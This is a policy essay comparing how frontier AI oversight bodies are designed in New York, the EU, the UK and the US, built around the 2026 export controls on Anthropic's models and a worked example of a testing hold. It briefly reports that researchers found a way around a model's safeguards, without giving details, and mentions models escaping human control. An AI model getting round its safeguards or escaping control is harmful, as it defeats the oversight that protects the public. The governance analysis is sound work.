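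In the pathogen example, the institute could test the model only if the developer let it. It could then warn the developer and ministers, but the developer would be free to release the model anyway. If the institute embarrasses a company in public, it risks losing access to that company's next model. But companies may show more to testers who can't fine them, and the institute has had early access to some of the most capable models. It was among the organisations that tested the safeguards on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 before its launch in June 2026.

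An institute that makes no binding decisions doesn't need an appeal panel. It still spends public money, and the National Audit Office can examine how well it spends it, as it can for other central government bodies. The auditor could ask whether the institute chose the right models to test and whether anyone in government responded to its warnings, but it can't question the government's policy objectives, such as the choice not to give the institute any powers.

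### Voluntary testing in the United States

The United States has no federal AI safety regulator, and the FINRA-style body that Google and others proposed doesn't exist. The country's main civilian testing centre, the Commerce Department's CAISI, relies on voluntary agreements with developers. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick changed its name from the AI Safety Institute and focused it more on national security and American competitiveness. He didn't need a new law to do this, and a later secretary could change it again without one.

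On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an order on testing advanced models before release. Nothing in its testing framework authorises compulsory licensing or clearance of new models, as Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) notes, citing section 3(c). Yet some officials had earlier compared their plans to an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves medicines, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*.

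Under President Trump's executive order on AI cybersecurity, a developer may let the government examine a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure, and may help the government choose those partners. A draft from May had allowed 90 days, while some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Agencies had until 1 August to design this process and classified tests of models' hacking ability. According to Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework*, the order didn't define the "covered frontier models" to which it applies.

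Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* explains that the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, decides which models the order covers. The order divides the testing among several security agencies. AI Safety Newsletter's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* reports that CAISI lost the central role because officials wanted the traditional national security agencies to lead.

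There is a good argument for moving tests from CAISI to the NSA, which knows more about hacking than a small civilian centre does and can compare a model's abilities with classified methods. But the move makes outside review harder. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) can examine the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, and sue if the department withholds files. It can't sue for records about activities that the president has designated as foreign intelligence. A president who moves the tests may therefore also prevent the GAO from suing for their records.

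The order also focuses on hacking, so it may not cover the model in the example, which might help someone make a pathogen. Even if it did, the developer could decline to take part. In June the government showed that it had another way to stop a release.

### The June 2026 export controls

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5, for general use, had strong safeguards against misuse for hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected organisations, for defending their systems.

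Three days later, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring a licence before any foreign national could access either model, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone. The president had signed an order disclaiming compulsory licences for AI models ten days before the letter, but the commerce secretary imposed this one under a different law.

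The government didn't publish the letter or its reasons. Researchers at Amazon had found a way around some of Fable's safeguards, and officials apparently feared this workaround would expose the model's full hacking abilities to anyone, including foreign intelligence services. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a power to control emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a power to require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence agencies in countries such as China and Russia.

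Mayer Brown accepts that the reported abilities gave the government some factual basis for its fear, but calls a worldwide ban on access by foreigners unprecedented. The department had told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely, without receiving the technology or source code behind it, wasn't an export. Congress was considering a bill to bring remote access under export controls, which suggests that some legislators thought the department lacked the power it had just used.

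Anthropic objected to the decision itself in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It argued that the method exposed only minor, already known software flaws, that other public models could find them too, and that applying the same standard to everyone would halt almost all new releases. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it added that every model it tested, including much weaker ones, could reproduce the one working attack in Amazon's report. Anthropic had a commercial interest in this conclusion, but anyone with the report and access to the other models can check it by repeating the test.

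Anthropic also objected to the process. It believes the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent and fair procedure set out in law and based on technical facts. So the company and the government disagreed more about how to use this power than about whether it should exist.

On 26 June the government eased the controls by letting a group of approved American organisations use Mythos 5 again. A Commerce Department spokesman told Fortune (2026) that the department had worked over two weeks to protect both security and America's lead in AI. On 30 June the department lifted the controls entirely, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's method in more than 99% of cases but also refused more harmless requests. It had also promised the government earlier access to future models and faster notice of new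 ways around its safeguards. DW reports that a letter from Lutnick tied the end of the controls to commitments of this kind.

Outsiders can't tell which of these changes mattered. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If that is right, the government's own testers thought well of safeguards that its commerce secretary had considered too weak. The secretary may have had secret information that justified his caution, misunderstood a routine finding, or wanted concessions. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that the Department of War had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in February, which led some people to suspect the government was singling the company out.

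In this episode, a politician acted within three days of the release, while the technical testers had no power to act. This doesn't fit the usual argument for independence, in which politicians delay and regulators want to act. That speed would have been valuable if the danger had been as great as officials feared, and even a needless suspension wouldn't prove that the decision was careless. The stronger criticism is that the government gave no public reasons, so nobody could check whether it had examined the evidence properly or tell a sound decision from a punishment.

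Courts offer little help in such cases because the export control law exempts most decisions made under it from the ordinary rules on judicial review of agencies. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued anyway, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its legal powers. Because the controls have ended, the court may have nothing left to decide. If so, the department could use the same power again without a ruling on whether it is lawful.

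The letter also made voluntary requests harder to refuse. On 26 June OpenAI said that, at the government's request, it was initially limiting its own new model to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* describes this as a government restriction. OpenAI had no legal duty to agree, but it had just seen a competitor lose its best product overnight. A request from an official with that power works much like an order, and leaves even less for a court or an auditor to examine.

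### The White House Accord

The accord that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed with President Trump on 29 September is also voluntary. On 3 December the White House said that the companies would set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026).

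The auditors will start work a month before the minimum standards are due, so at first they may have little to audit against except the companies' own rules. The companies will also be hiring and paying the auditors. The audits may still be useful, since an outsider with access to internal files can find problems that don't show in a published framework. But the accord is not legally binding, and it creates no regulator with a duty to read and respond to the reports.

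The White House's AI task force is also carrying out a 120-day review. If the 120 days began when the companies signed the accord, the review is due around 27 January 2027. Until then it is too early to tell whether the accord is a step towards a regulator or a substitute for one. The president will make that choice, and could tighten or abandon these arrangements without Congress. The GAO can report on how federal agencies carry out the decision, but ordinarily not on what the companies' auditors find.

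| | New York: DIGIT | EU: AI Office | UK: AI Security Institute | US federal government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints and removes its leaders | The financial regulator, whose superintendent the governor appoints | The European Commission | The government | The president and the commerce secretary |
| Who can instruct it | The superintendent and, in practice, the governor | The Commission, but not national governments | Ministers | The president and the commerce secretary |
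| Who pays | Large developers, through the state budget | The EU budget | British taxpayers | Federal taxpayers; companies pay their own auditors under the accord |
| What it can compel | Registration, published frameworks and incident reports | Documents, access for testing, and limits on a model or its withdrawal, backed by large fines | Nothing | CAISI: nothing. Commerce Department: export licences |
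| Who reviews its decisions | State courts | EU courts, which can also change fines | Nobody, as it makes no binding decisions | Federal courts, with little power over export controls |
| Whether a state auditor can examine it | Yes, but access to confidential reports is uncertain | Yes, with a treaty right to documents | Yes, but not the government's policy objectives | Yes, but access to intelligence files is limited |
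| Results by early December 2026 | Registration has opened; too early to judge | A code of practice; too early to judge enforcement | Early access to models when developers agree | Two models offline for almost three weeks; too early to judge the accord |

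## How a frontier AI safety authority could be designed

No public body that now oversees frontier AI combines the power to stop a release, protection from politicians and a duty to open its files to an auditor. A frontier AI safety authority, a public body with power to judge and act on the safety of the most capable models, could have all three. Its designers can borrow from bank supervision, but because AI differs from banking, some of the borrowed features would be more useful and others nearly worthless.

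### How AI differs from banking

Khan (2026) counts roughly five leading developers in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a critique of an OpenAI proposal with the same title. The ECB, by comparison, directly supervises more than a hundred banks. An authority regulating so few firms could test every important model with its own staff. Khan points out that governments usually license private assessors when there are too many firms to examine directly, which isn't true here.

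The small number of frontier AI firms also weakens a safeguard. In banking, a minister can publish a general direction without deciding any particular case, because the direction affects hundreds of firms. A general direction about AI models with a certain ability might affect only one model, and everyone would know which one.

Models also change within months. A bank's licence can last for decades, but a finding that a model is safe goes out of date when the developer retrains the model or loosens its safeguards. Nguyen and colleagues therefore propose certifying a developer's processes and continuous monitoring rather than a model at a single point in time. Slow forms of review, such as ordinary lawsuits, are much less useful for the same reason.

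The case for letting the regulator act first and justify its decision afterwards is stronger for frontier AI than for banking. A supervisor can't easily reopen a bank it has wrongly closed, but a developer can still release a model that was wrongly held back for a month. A mistaken release may be permanent, especially if the developer publishes the model's weights, because anyone can then copy them.

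The science of testing AI models is not settled. Nguyen and colleagues note that models outgrow the standard tests, and that testers often report results without saying how uncertain they are. According to Khan, there is no accepted way to measure how close a model is to escaping human control, or to improving its successors without much human help. An outside reviewer is therefore unlikely to have a better test than the authority, which weakens merits review. This uncertainty about testing also undermines the part of the case for independence that depends on the regulator forecasting better than the minister. An AI authority could claim to be more patient than a minister and more willing to run another test, but it could not claim much foresight.

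Some of the authority's findings will be security secrets. A bank's secrets mostly stop being sensitive once the bank has closed or recovered, but a report on how a model helped someone design a pathogen could stay dangerous for decades. Nguyen and colleagues add that an authority with early access to every leading model would be one of the world's most valuable targets for spies. Public hearings and published reasons can therefore do less to hold the authority accountable than they do in banking, so it is more important that someone outside the authority can read its files.

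Most of the experts an authority would need work for the companies it would regulate. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, reports that nearly 70% of people with new AI doctorates go straight into the private sector. Khan thinks a credible authority must hire from the developers, and that it is almost unavoidable that some staff will return to them. Freedom to set pay is therefore more important than in banking, and cooling-off rules are more burdensome. An examiner can lose much of what makes them employable during a year away from AI, so the authority should pay them for that year.

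### What the proposals would do

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) suggests making CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, permanent. Once CAISI had enough staff, developers would have to let it evaluate the most capable models before releasing them publicly. CAISI could recommend changes but could not block a release. The developer would decide whether to release the model, then publish CAISI's findings and its own response.

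CAISI's director would report to the commerce secretary or another senior cabinet-level official, so the plan offers little protection from politicians. If CAISI missed its deadline, even for lack of staff, the developer could release the model without penalty. A politician could therefore weaken oversight just by underfunding CAISI. Khan suggests a time-limited extension instead of automatic permission, which would remove most of this problem. OpenAI reasonably wants to avoid a single gatekeeper, but disclosure can't undo the release of a model that turns out to be catastrophic.

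Anthropic (2026) published a framework the same month with options for an agency that could block a model. Under one option, the agency could act only on listed violations, such as a missing report or an evaluation that found a significant risk, and not on its own assessment of the risk. Under another, it would have to ask a court to block the model. These limits would restrain a government that wanted to punish a company, but they would also leave the agency unable to act if the evaluator was too lenient. Anthropic suggests that the government rate evaluators and randomly assign the best ones, particularly in high-stakes cases. Both companies would be subject to the rules they propose.

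*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, published in August by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes a more demanding plan. A federal regulator would set minimum standards for developers' safety frameworks, and its examiners would check whether each developer followed its framework and whether the framework was good enough. One team would work like the Federal Reserve's standing teams at the largest banks. Accredited private verifiers might later help check whether developers followed their frameworks, but they would never judge whether the frameworks were good enough.

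In an emergency, named senior officials could halt a model's development, internal use or release. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. If the government did, the order would stay in force until the court ruled or a fixed limit was reached. The law would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it, and the Government Accountability Office (GAO) would review each of the regulator's functions before then.

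The nine-year limit makes Congress review the results, but it gives developers good reason to lobby for renewal if the regulator is lenient and for expiry if it is strict. The review would also come late, because if five developers each submitted two models a year, the regulator would have judged 90 models by the time the law expired. An audit in the second year would therefore be more useful than one in the eighth.

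Nguyen and colleagues, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, would separate standard-setting from testing. They also want a small security-cleared group to pass on intelligence about threats, which would improve the tests without the government writing them. Results would come in three tiers: public ratings, confidential findings for the developer, and classified details. They would set up these tiers before the first classified finding, because officials tend to expand secrecy when nobody has defined its limits. They don't say who could stop a release.

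The most detailed legal text is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. Licensed verifiers would have 72 hours to tell the commerce secretary about any imminent catastrophic risk. The secretary could then suspend the model for up to 45 days, and afterwards for renewable 90-day periods. The secretary would have to consult a new under secretary for AI security but wouldn't need that official's agreement.

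| | Who judges a model | Who can stop it | Main protection from political pressure | Main outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | CAISI | Nobody but the developer | Permanent status in law | Published findings |
| Anthropic | Independent evaluators, perhaps later an agency | An agency or a court | Listed grounds for action and equal treatment | Fast court review |
| ARI | Government examiners, perhaps with private verifiers | Named senior officials, then a court | Criteria set in law | Courts and GAO reviews |
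| Nguyen and colleagues | Institutions with a record of public service | Not specified | Intelligence agencies advise but don't write the tests | Seats for allies and public interest groups |
| FRONTIER Act | Licensed private verifiers | The commerce secretary | Written findings and a fixed procedure | A hearing, one federal court and reports to Congress |

These proposals set careful rules for companies but contain much less about the regulator. None would stop a president from telling officials to release a particular model. ARI's proposal comes closest to providing for an audit of the regulator. Under the FRONTIER Act, the GAO would report yearly on the market for verifiers, but not on how the secretary uses the emergency power.

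### Four jobs that need different rules

Politicians have a good claim to control some of the authority's work, but almost none to control the rest. Much of the disagreement about independence comes from treating that work as a single job.

| Job | Who should decide | Who may instruct | Who should review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the acceptable level of risk | The legislature, with a minister filling in details | The minister, in public and only for future models | Parliament, and courts on legality |
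| Writing test standards | The authority | Nobody | An expert committee before use, and the state auditor on process |
| Judging one model | A panel of the authority's officials | Nobody | An appeal panel, courts and the state auditor; the expert committee for some clearances |
| Emergency orders | The authority for up to 30 days, then a court | Nobody may order a release; a minister may order a hold under the same rules | The appeal panel within ten days, then courts and the state auditor |

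Elected politicians should decide how much risk to accept, because that is a value judgement. The FRONTIER Act would treat a developer's precautions as acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking account of the likelihood and size of each. Suppose a model would bring $20 billion in benefits and has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, so on a simple reading the model passes. Many voters would refuse that gamble, and under the bill a private verifier would assess it.

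A legislature could list abilities that no public model may provide, or set a maximum permitted chance of disaster. A minister could add detail through published directions. Each direction should apply only to models submitted after its publication. There are so few developers that a minister could otherwise rescue or punish one company by issuing a "general" policy while that company's model was under examination.

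Khan warns that whoever defines the benchmark defines what counts as dangerous, even though test standards look technical. Developers know too much for the authority to exclude them from drafting the standards, so Khan proposes that the methods be published, that outsiders validate them and that the authority decide the final wording. A standing committee like the one that reviews American reactors could examine each standard before the authority used it. Merits review is best done at this stage, because experts can still correct a poor test before anyone relies on it.

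ARI would also forbid the regulator to lower safety margins from one cycle to the next. This would stop a weak regulator from giving way to pressure, but some early standards will be mistakes. ARI would allow new technical standards that keep the same margin of safety, but that requires measuring the margin, and the science for doing so doesn't exist yet.

The no-instruction rule should apply in full when the authority judges an individual model. Ministers could submit evidence in writing, and officials would log every contact. Appeals will come only from developers who were refused, so the expert committee should re-examine a random sample of cleared models to catch careless clearances.

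Ministers should be able to order an emergency hold on a model, because in June 2026 a politician acted within days when the technical testers had no power to act. They should have to follow the same procedure as the authority, including written reasons and a fast appeal, because a hold can also be used to punish a company. They shouldn't be able to cancel the authority's hold, since the no-instruction rule is meant to guard against politicians being too lenient. Any hold longer than 30 days would need a court's agreement, which would stop unelected officials from banning a model indefinitely on their own judgement.

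### One model from submission to release

Suppose a developer submits a model on 1 March and plans to release it two weeks later. The authority wants to know whether the model would help an amateur make a pathogen. It recruits 40 people with basic laboratory training and gives them harmless tasks that require similar skills. Half can use the model and half can use only the internet. Eight of the 20 with the model succeed, compared with four of the 20 without it.

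This result is an uncertain warning. If the model gave no help, chance would still produce a gap at least this large in its favour about 15% of the time. On 14 March the authority orders a 30-day hold so that it can repeat the test with 100 people in each group. If the same proportions appeared again, 40 against 20, chance would be very unlikely to produce that gap.

The hold can be justified even if the model is probably safe. Suppose a month's delay costs the public $300 million in lost benefits, and releasing a dangerous version would do $30 billion of harm. The hold is then worthwhile if it has more than a 1% chance of preventing such a release. The authority should record a calculation like this when it makes the decision, and mark which figures are guesses, so that a later reviewer can judge the reasoning instead of the result.

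The emergency powers in the American proposals fit this case badly. Under ARI's plan, a court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. Under the FRONTIER Act, the secretary would have to determine, at least preliminarily, that a catastrophic risk was present or impending. One small trial might not be enough for either. ARI's plan offers another route, since it would require developers' frameworks to provide for halting work while the adequacy of a safeguard is in dispute. It would be simpler for the law to create a short testing hold, available once per model on weaker evidence. The hold order should also state whether the developer's own staff may keep using the model, since a ban on release alone would still allow internal use.

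Two days later the minister calls the head of the authority, wanting the model released because a Chinese company is about to launch a competing one. The head can listen but can't accept an instruction, and the call goes in the log. If intelligence reports show that a foreign model already gives amateurs the same help, though, the hold would prevent little harm. The minister can send that evidence in writing for the examiners to weigh.

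On 18 March the developer appeals. It argues that the test was too small and that the examiners switched off the filter that ordinary users would face. The appeal panel rejects the argument about size, because the small sample is the reason for the hold. It accepts the argument about the filter, because the authority's rules require tests with and without it. The panel leaves the hold in place but orders the authority to include tests with the filter in the larger trial.

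The panel can do all this without deciding how dangerous the model is, but it has to be quick. The ECB's appeal panel has two months to give an opinion, which is longer than the hold would last. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer has ten days to ask for a hearing and the secretary has another 30 to decide, so a decision could come as late as day 40, before the bill's 45-day order expires but after a 30-day one would have. Courts would also have to wait for a final order, except where a developer raised a constitutional claim.

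The larger trial ends on 9 April. 24 of 100 people succeed with the filter on, compared with 22 of 100 with only the internet. The authority lifts the hold the next day, on condition that the developer reports any way around the filter.

### What an auditor would find a year later

The file contains two facts that outsiders don't know. The minister telephoned again on 5 April, and that call appears in an examiner's email but not in the log. Five months before the hold, the authority got a similarly uncertain result for another company's model and cleared the model without repeating the test.

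A full audit exemption is meant to protect the authority from political pressure, but in this case it would hide evidence of that pressure. An auditor could at most check the authority's accounts, and would find them accurate because the authority paid 240 participants the correct amounts. The developer can't find out how the authority treated its competitor, and the appeal panel saw only one case. Parliament can ask about the minister's calls, but it doesn't know that one is missing from the log.

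If the law limits the auditor to reviewing process but gives access to every document, an auditor with security clearance can find both facts. Comparing the two files shows that the authority had no written rule for uncertain results and treated two similar results differently. The auditor reports this and the missing call publicly, but keeps the model's abilities in a classified annex. The auditor recommends a written rule and a new test of the earlier model, without saying which decision was right.

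This kind of audit might find nothing wrong with an authority that follows its procedures perfectly but relies on a useless test. The expert committee has to catch that problem, which is one reason to have both the audit and the committee.

An auditor with power to review the merits would have to decide whether the hold was justified. The auditor would need specialists, an archived copy of the model and an opinion on how much help for amateurs is too much. By then the auditor would also know that the larger trial found almost nothing and that newer models can do far more, and could easily conclude that the authority wasted a month.

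Suppose the authority holds ten models after similar warnings and one proves dangerous. By the earlier figures, the ten holds cost $3 billion and prevent $30 billion of harm. An auditor who judged each hold by its outcome would still call nine mistakes, which is the hindsight problem that bank supervisors fear.

Merits review has one advantage, in that an auditor with the skills to retest the earlier model might discover that it was dangerous, while a process auditor could only recommend that someone else examine it. The law can recover most of this benefit by requiring the expert committee to retest a model at the auditor's request. It could also require a full inquiry into the merits after a serious accident, much as Britain lets its auditor examine the merits once the Bank of England has used its powers on a failing bank. At other times, a process audit with full access to documents seems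 clearly the best of the three options.

Governments are more likely to weaken the auditor's access than any other part of the design. The law should explicitly entitle the auditor to read classified test files, provide a secure room for reading them and pay for the security clearances. It should also let the auditor challenge a decision to classify a document, because officials might classify documents that are embarrassing but contain no security secrets.

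### The United States after *Slaughter*

This case would end differently in the United States. Since the *Slaughter* ruling, the president can probably dismiss the head of any agency with power to order a hold. Under the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary, who also answers to the president, makes the decision. If either of them wants the model released, nobody inside the government can prevent it.

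Congress can't solve this by giving the job to the Federal Reserve, because judging AI models has little to do with monetary policy. Jones Day points out that, according to the Supreme Court's opinion in the Federal Reserve case, Congress may not assign the central bank extra regulatory powers that are only loosely connected to monetary policy.

A more promising approach is to separate testing from deciding. Sidley's *The End of the Independent Agency* (2026) suggests that Congress can probably still protect the heads of bodies that only investigate and report, such as the Chemical Safety Board, from removal by the president. Congress could create a testing board of this kind and leave the decision to hold a model to the secretary. The secretary would also compel developers to submit their models, since compelling them counts as executive power.

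The board would send its finding to Congress and the secretary at the same time. A president could still get the model released, but only by having an official overrule a finding that members of Congress had already read. The Supreme Court hasn't said exactly which bodies qualify for this protection, so a lawsuit could undo the arrangement.

The supermajority rules that the Congressional Research Service lists offer less protection than they seem to. If a five-member commission needed four votes to clear a model its staff had flagged, the president could dismiss the two opposition members and appoint more agreeable people. The rule would work only if the law reserved those two seats for the opposition party and the Senate refused weak nominees. A vacancy could then leave every flagged model blocked, including safe ones.

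The FRONTIER Act has one protection that other countries could copy. Its emergency procedure would be the only legal way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The secretary would have to publish the final order and its reasons, with some redactions, and send every order to four congressional committees within three days. In June, by contrast, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the controls on Anthropic's models in a post on X that cited his own department's evaluation, as Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) reports.

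But these duties apply only when the secretary restricts a model. If the under secretary recommends an order and the secretary declines to issue it, the bill doesn't require a written explanation. It could require the secretary to send Congress the recommendation and the reasons for rejecting it, with a classified annex if necessary. This would probably do more to prevent political favours than any other small change to the bill.

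Another gap will grow over time. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that officials could raise the computing threshold that defines a frontier model but never lower it. ARI expects that models trained with less computing power will eventually match today's most capable ones, and these newer models could fall outside the law.

The bill is unlikely to pass in its present form. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that in September Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and thought the House might vote on a combined package in December. If Congress doesn't finish by early January, the sponsors will have to start again in a new Congress controlled by Democrats. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts the new majorities at 56 to 44 in the Senate and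 at least 259 to 173 in the House, well short of the two thirds needed to override a veto. Any American authority created before 2029 will therefore probably need President Trump's signature. He has encouraged the industry to police itself, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), and it would be surprising if he agreed to limit his own influence over the authority.

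### The European Union and the United Kingdom

The EU already has most of the necessary powers, since the Commission can demand access to a model and restrict it. But the AI Office lacks protection from the Commission. The Commission could adopt a rule that no commissioner may instruct the office about an individual model, and that staff must log every attempt to do so. It could adopt this rule quickly, but a later Commission could repeal it just as quickly.

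A separate EU agency would be more secure, but it would run into the Meroni doctrine, which limits how much discretion the EU can delegate. "Too dangerous to release" is a broad test, and nobody can yet write a narrower one. Legislators could follow the arrangement for failing banks, in which an agency prepares the decision and the Commission endorses the parts that involve discretion. Commission officials would need several days to read the test results, instead of the 24 hours allowed for banks. If the Commission rejected the agency's advice, it should have to publish its reasons. In the worked case, a commissioner who wanted the model released would have to sign that rejection.

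The European Court of Auditors already has a treaty right to the Commission's documents. If legislators create an agency, they should give the Court the same right to the agency's documents in its founding law. They should not copy the ECB's clause on "operational efficiency", which led to years of argument about which files auditors could see.

Britain has more freedom than either, because it has no written constitution to stop Parliament protecting a regulator's head from dismissal. The AI Security Institute would need an Act of Parliament giving it power to demand models and order holds, and barring it from taking instructions on individual cases. Ministers could set the acceptable level of risk in a public letter, as the Treasury does for financial regulators.

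Parliament could also reuse, with two changes, the rule that lets the National Audit Office examine the Bank of England's efficiency but not the merits of its policy decisions. The auditor should have an explicit right to see classified test results, and should be as free to examine a decision to clear a model as a decision to hold one.

The British version would have limited reach because most leading developers are American, and a company facing a 30-day hold in Britain could release its model everywhere else. The hold would then delay British users' access without protecting them from a pathogen made abroad with the model's help. The institute's early access to models, which companies grant voluntarily, may be more useful than the power to impose a hold, and a company that feared a hold might stop granting that access. Britain would do better to introduce compulsory powers jointly with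 the EU or the United States.

### Security agencies, capture and speed

Some officials would rather leave these decisions to the security agencies. These agencies know which foreign groups are trying to build weapons, can test models against classified methods and are already practised at keeping secrets. A new authority would take years to match them, and a leak in the meantime could be disastrous.

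This justifies involving them, but not putting them in charge. An agency that breaks into foreign computers would want to use a model that is good at hacking, so it has a conflict of interest in deciding who else should get it. The European Court of Justice raised a similar worry about governments that want access to the data they protect. Hatheway also argues that a review by intelligence officials and industry executives would be no better than leaving the decision to company bosses, and would neglect concerns such as privacy. The security-cleared group that Nguyen and colleagues describe would give the authority most of the benefit of involving them. In the worked case, the group's members could tell the examiners which laboratory tasks real attackers find hardest, and leave the verdict to the authority.

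Other critics expect the companies to capture any new body. Some capture probably will happen, because five firms employ most of the experts and will influence whoever regulates them. But the result has to be compared with having no authority. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* claims that all three top developers have abandoned or sidestepped some of their own safety promises in the past two years. ARI isn't neutral, because it wants regulation, but without an outside authority a company can change its promises whenever they become inconvenient.

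Designers can also make capture easier to detect. ARI would rotate examiners, route developers' payments to verifiers through a public fund and limit how much of a verifier's income came from one developer. If two examiners reached markedly different conclusions about the same developer, the regulator would investigate. With only five developers, examiners would soon return to ones they already know, so comparing their conclusions is probably more useful than rotating them. A state auditor who can read the files on every developer can make a similar comparison, because a regulator captured by one developer would be likely to treat that developer's uncertain results more leniently than its rivals' results.

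Capture by the whole industry is harder to spot, because the authority might be equally lenient with everyone. The expert committee's random retests would be the main defence. The committee would need members from universities, public laboratories and other countries, as well as former employees of AI developers.

Reviewing the authority's decisions can be useful even if a model is obsolete before the review ends. In the worked case, the appeal took days and led to a better test while the hold was still in force. An audit that arrives a year later is too late for the model it covers, but it can improve decisions about later models because the authority will still have many of the same methods, staff and habits. The speed of development is still a strong argument against letting a developer's lawsuit suspend a hold, and against asking an auditor to judge last year's model.

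The law has to specify whether a model stays on hold or can be released if the authority doesn't finish its tests on time. OpenAI would allow the release, and an indefinite hold would let a slow or underfunded authority stop the whole industry. A single 30-day extension, with a public notice that the authority has missed its deadline, would put pressure on the authority and the politicians who set its budget. After that, the authority should have to clear the model or persuade a court to keep it on hold.
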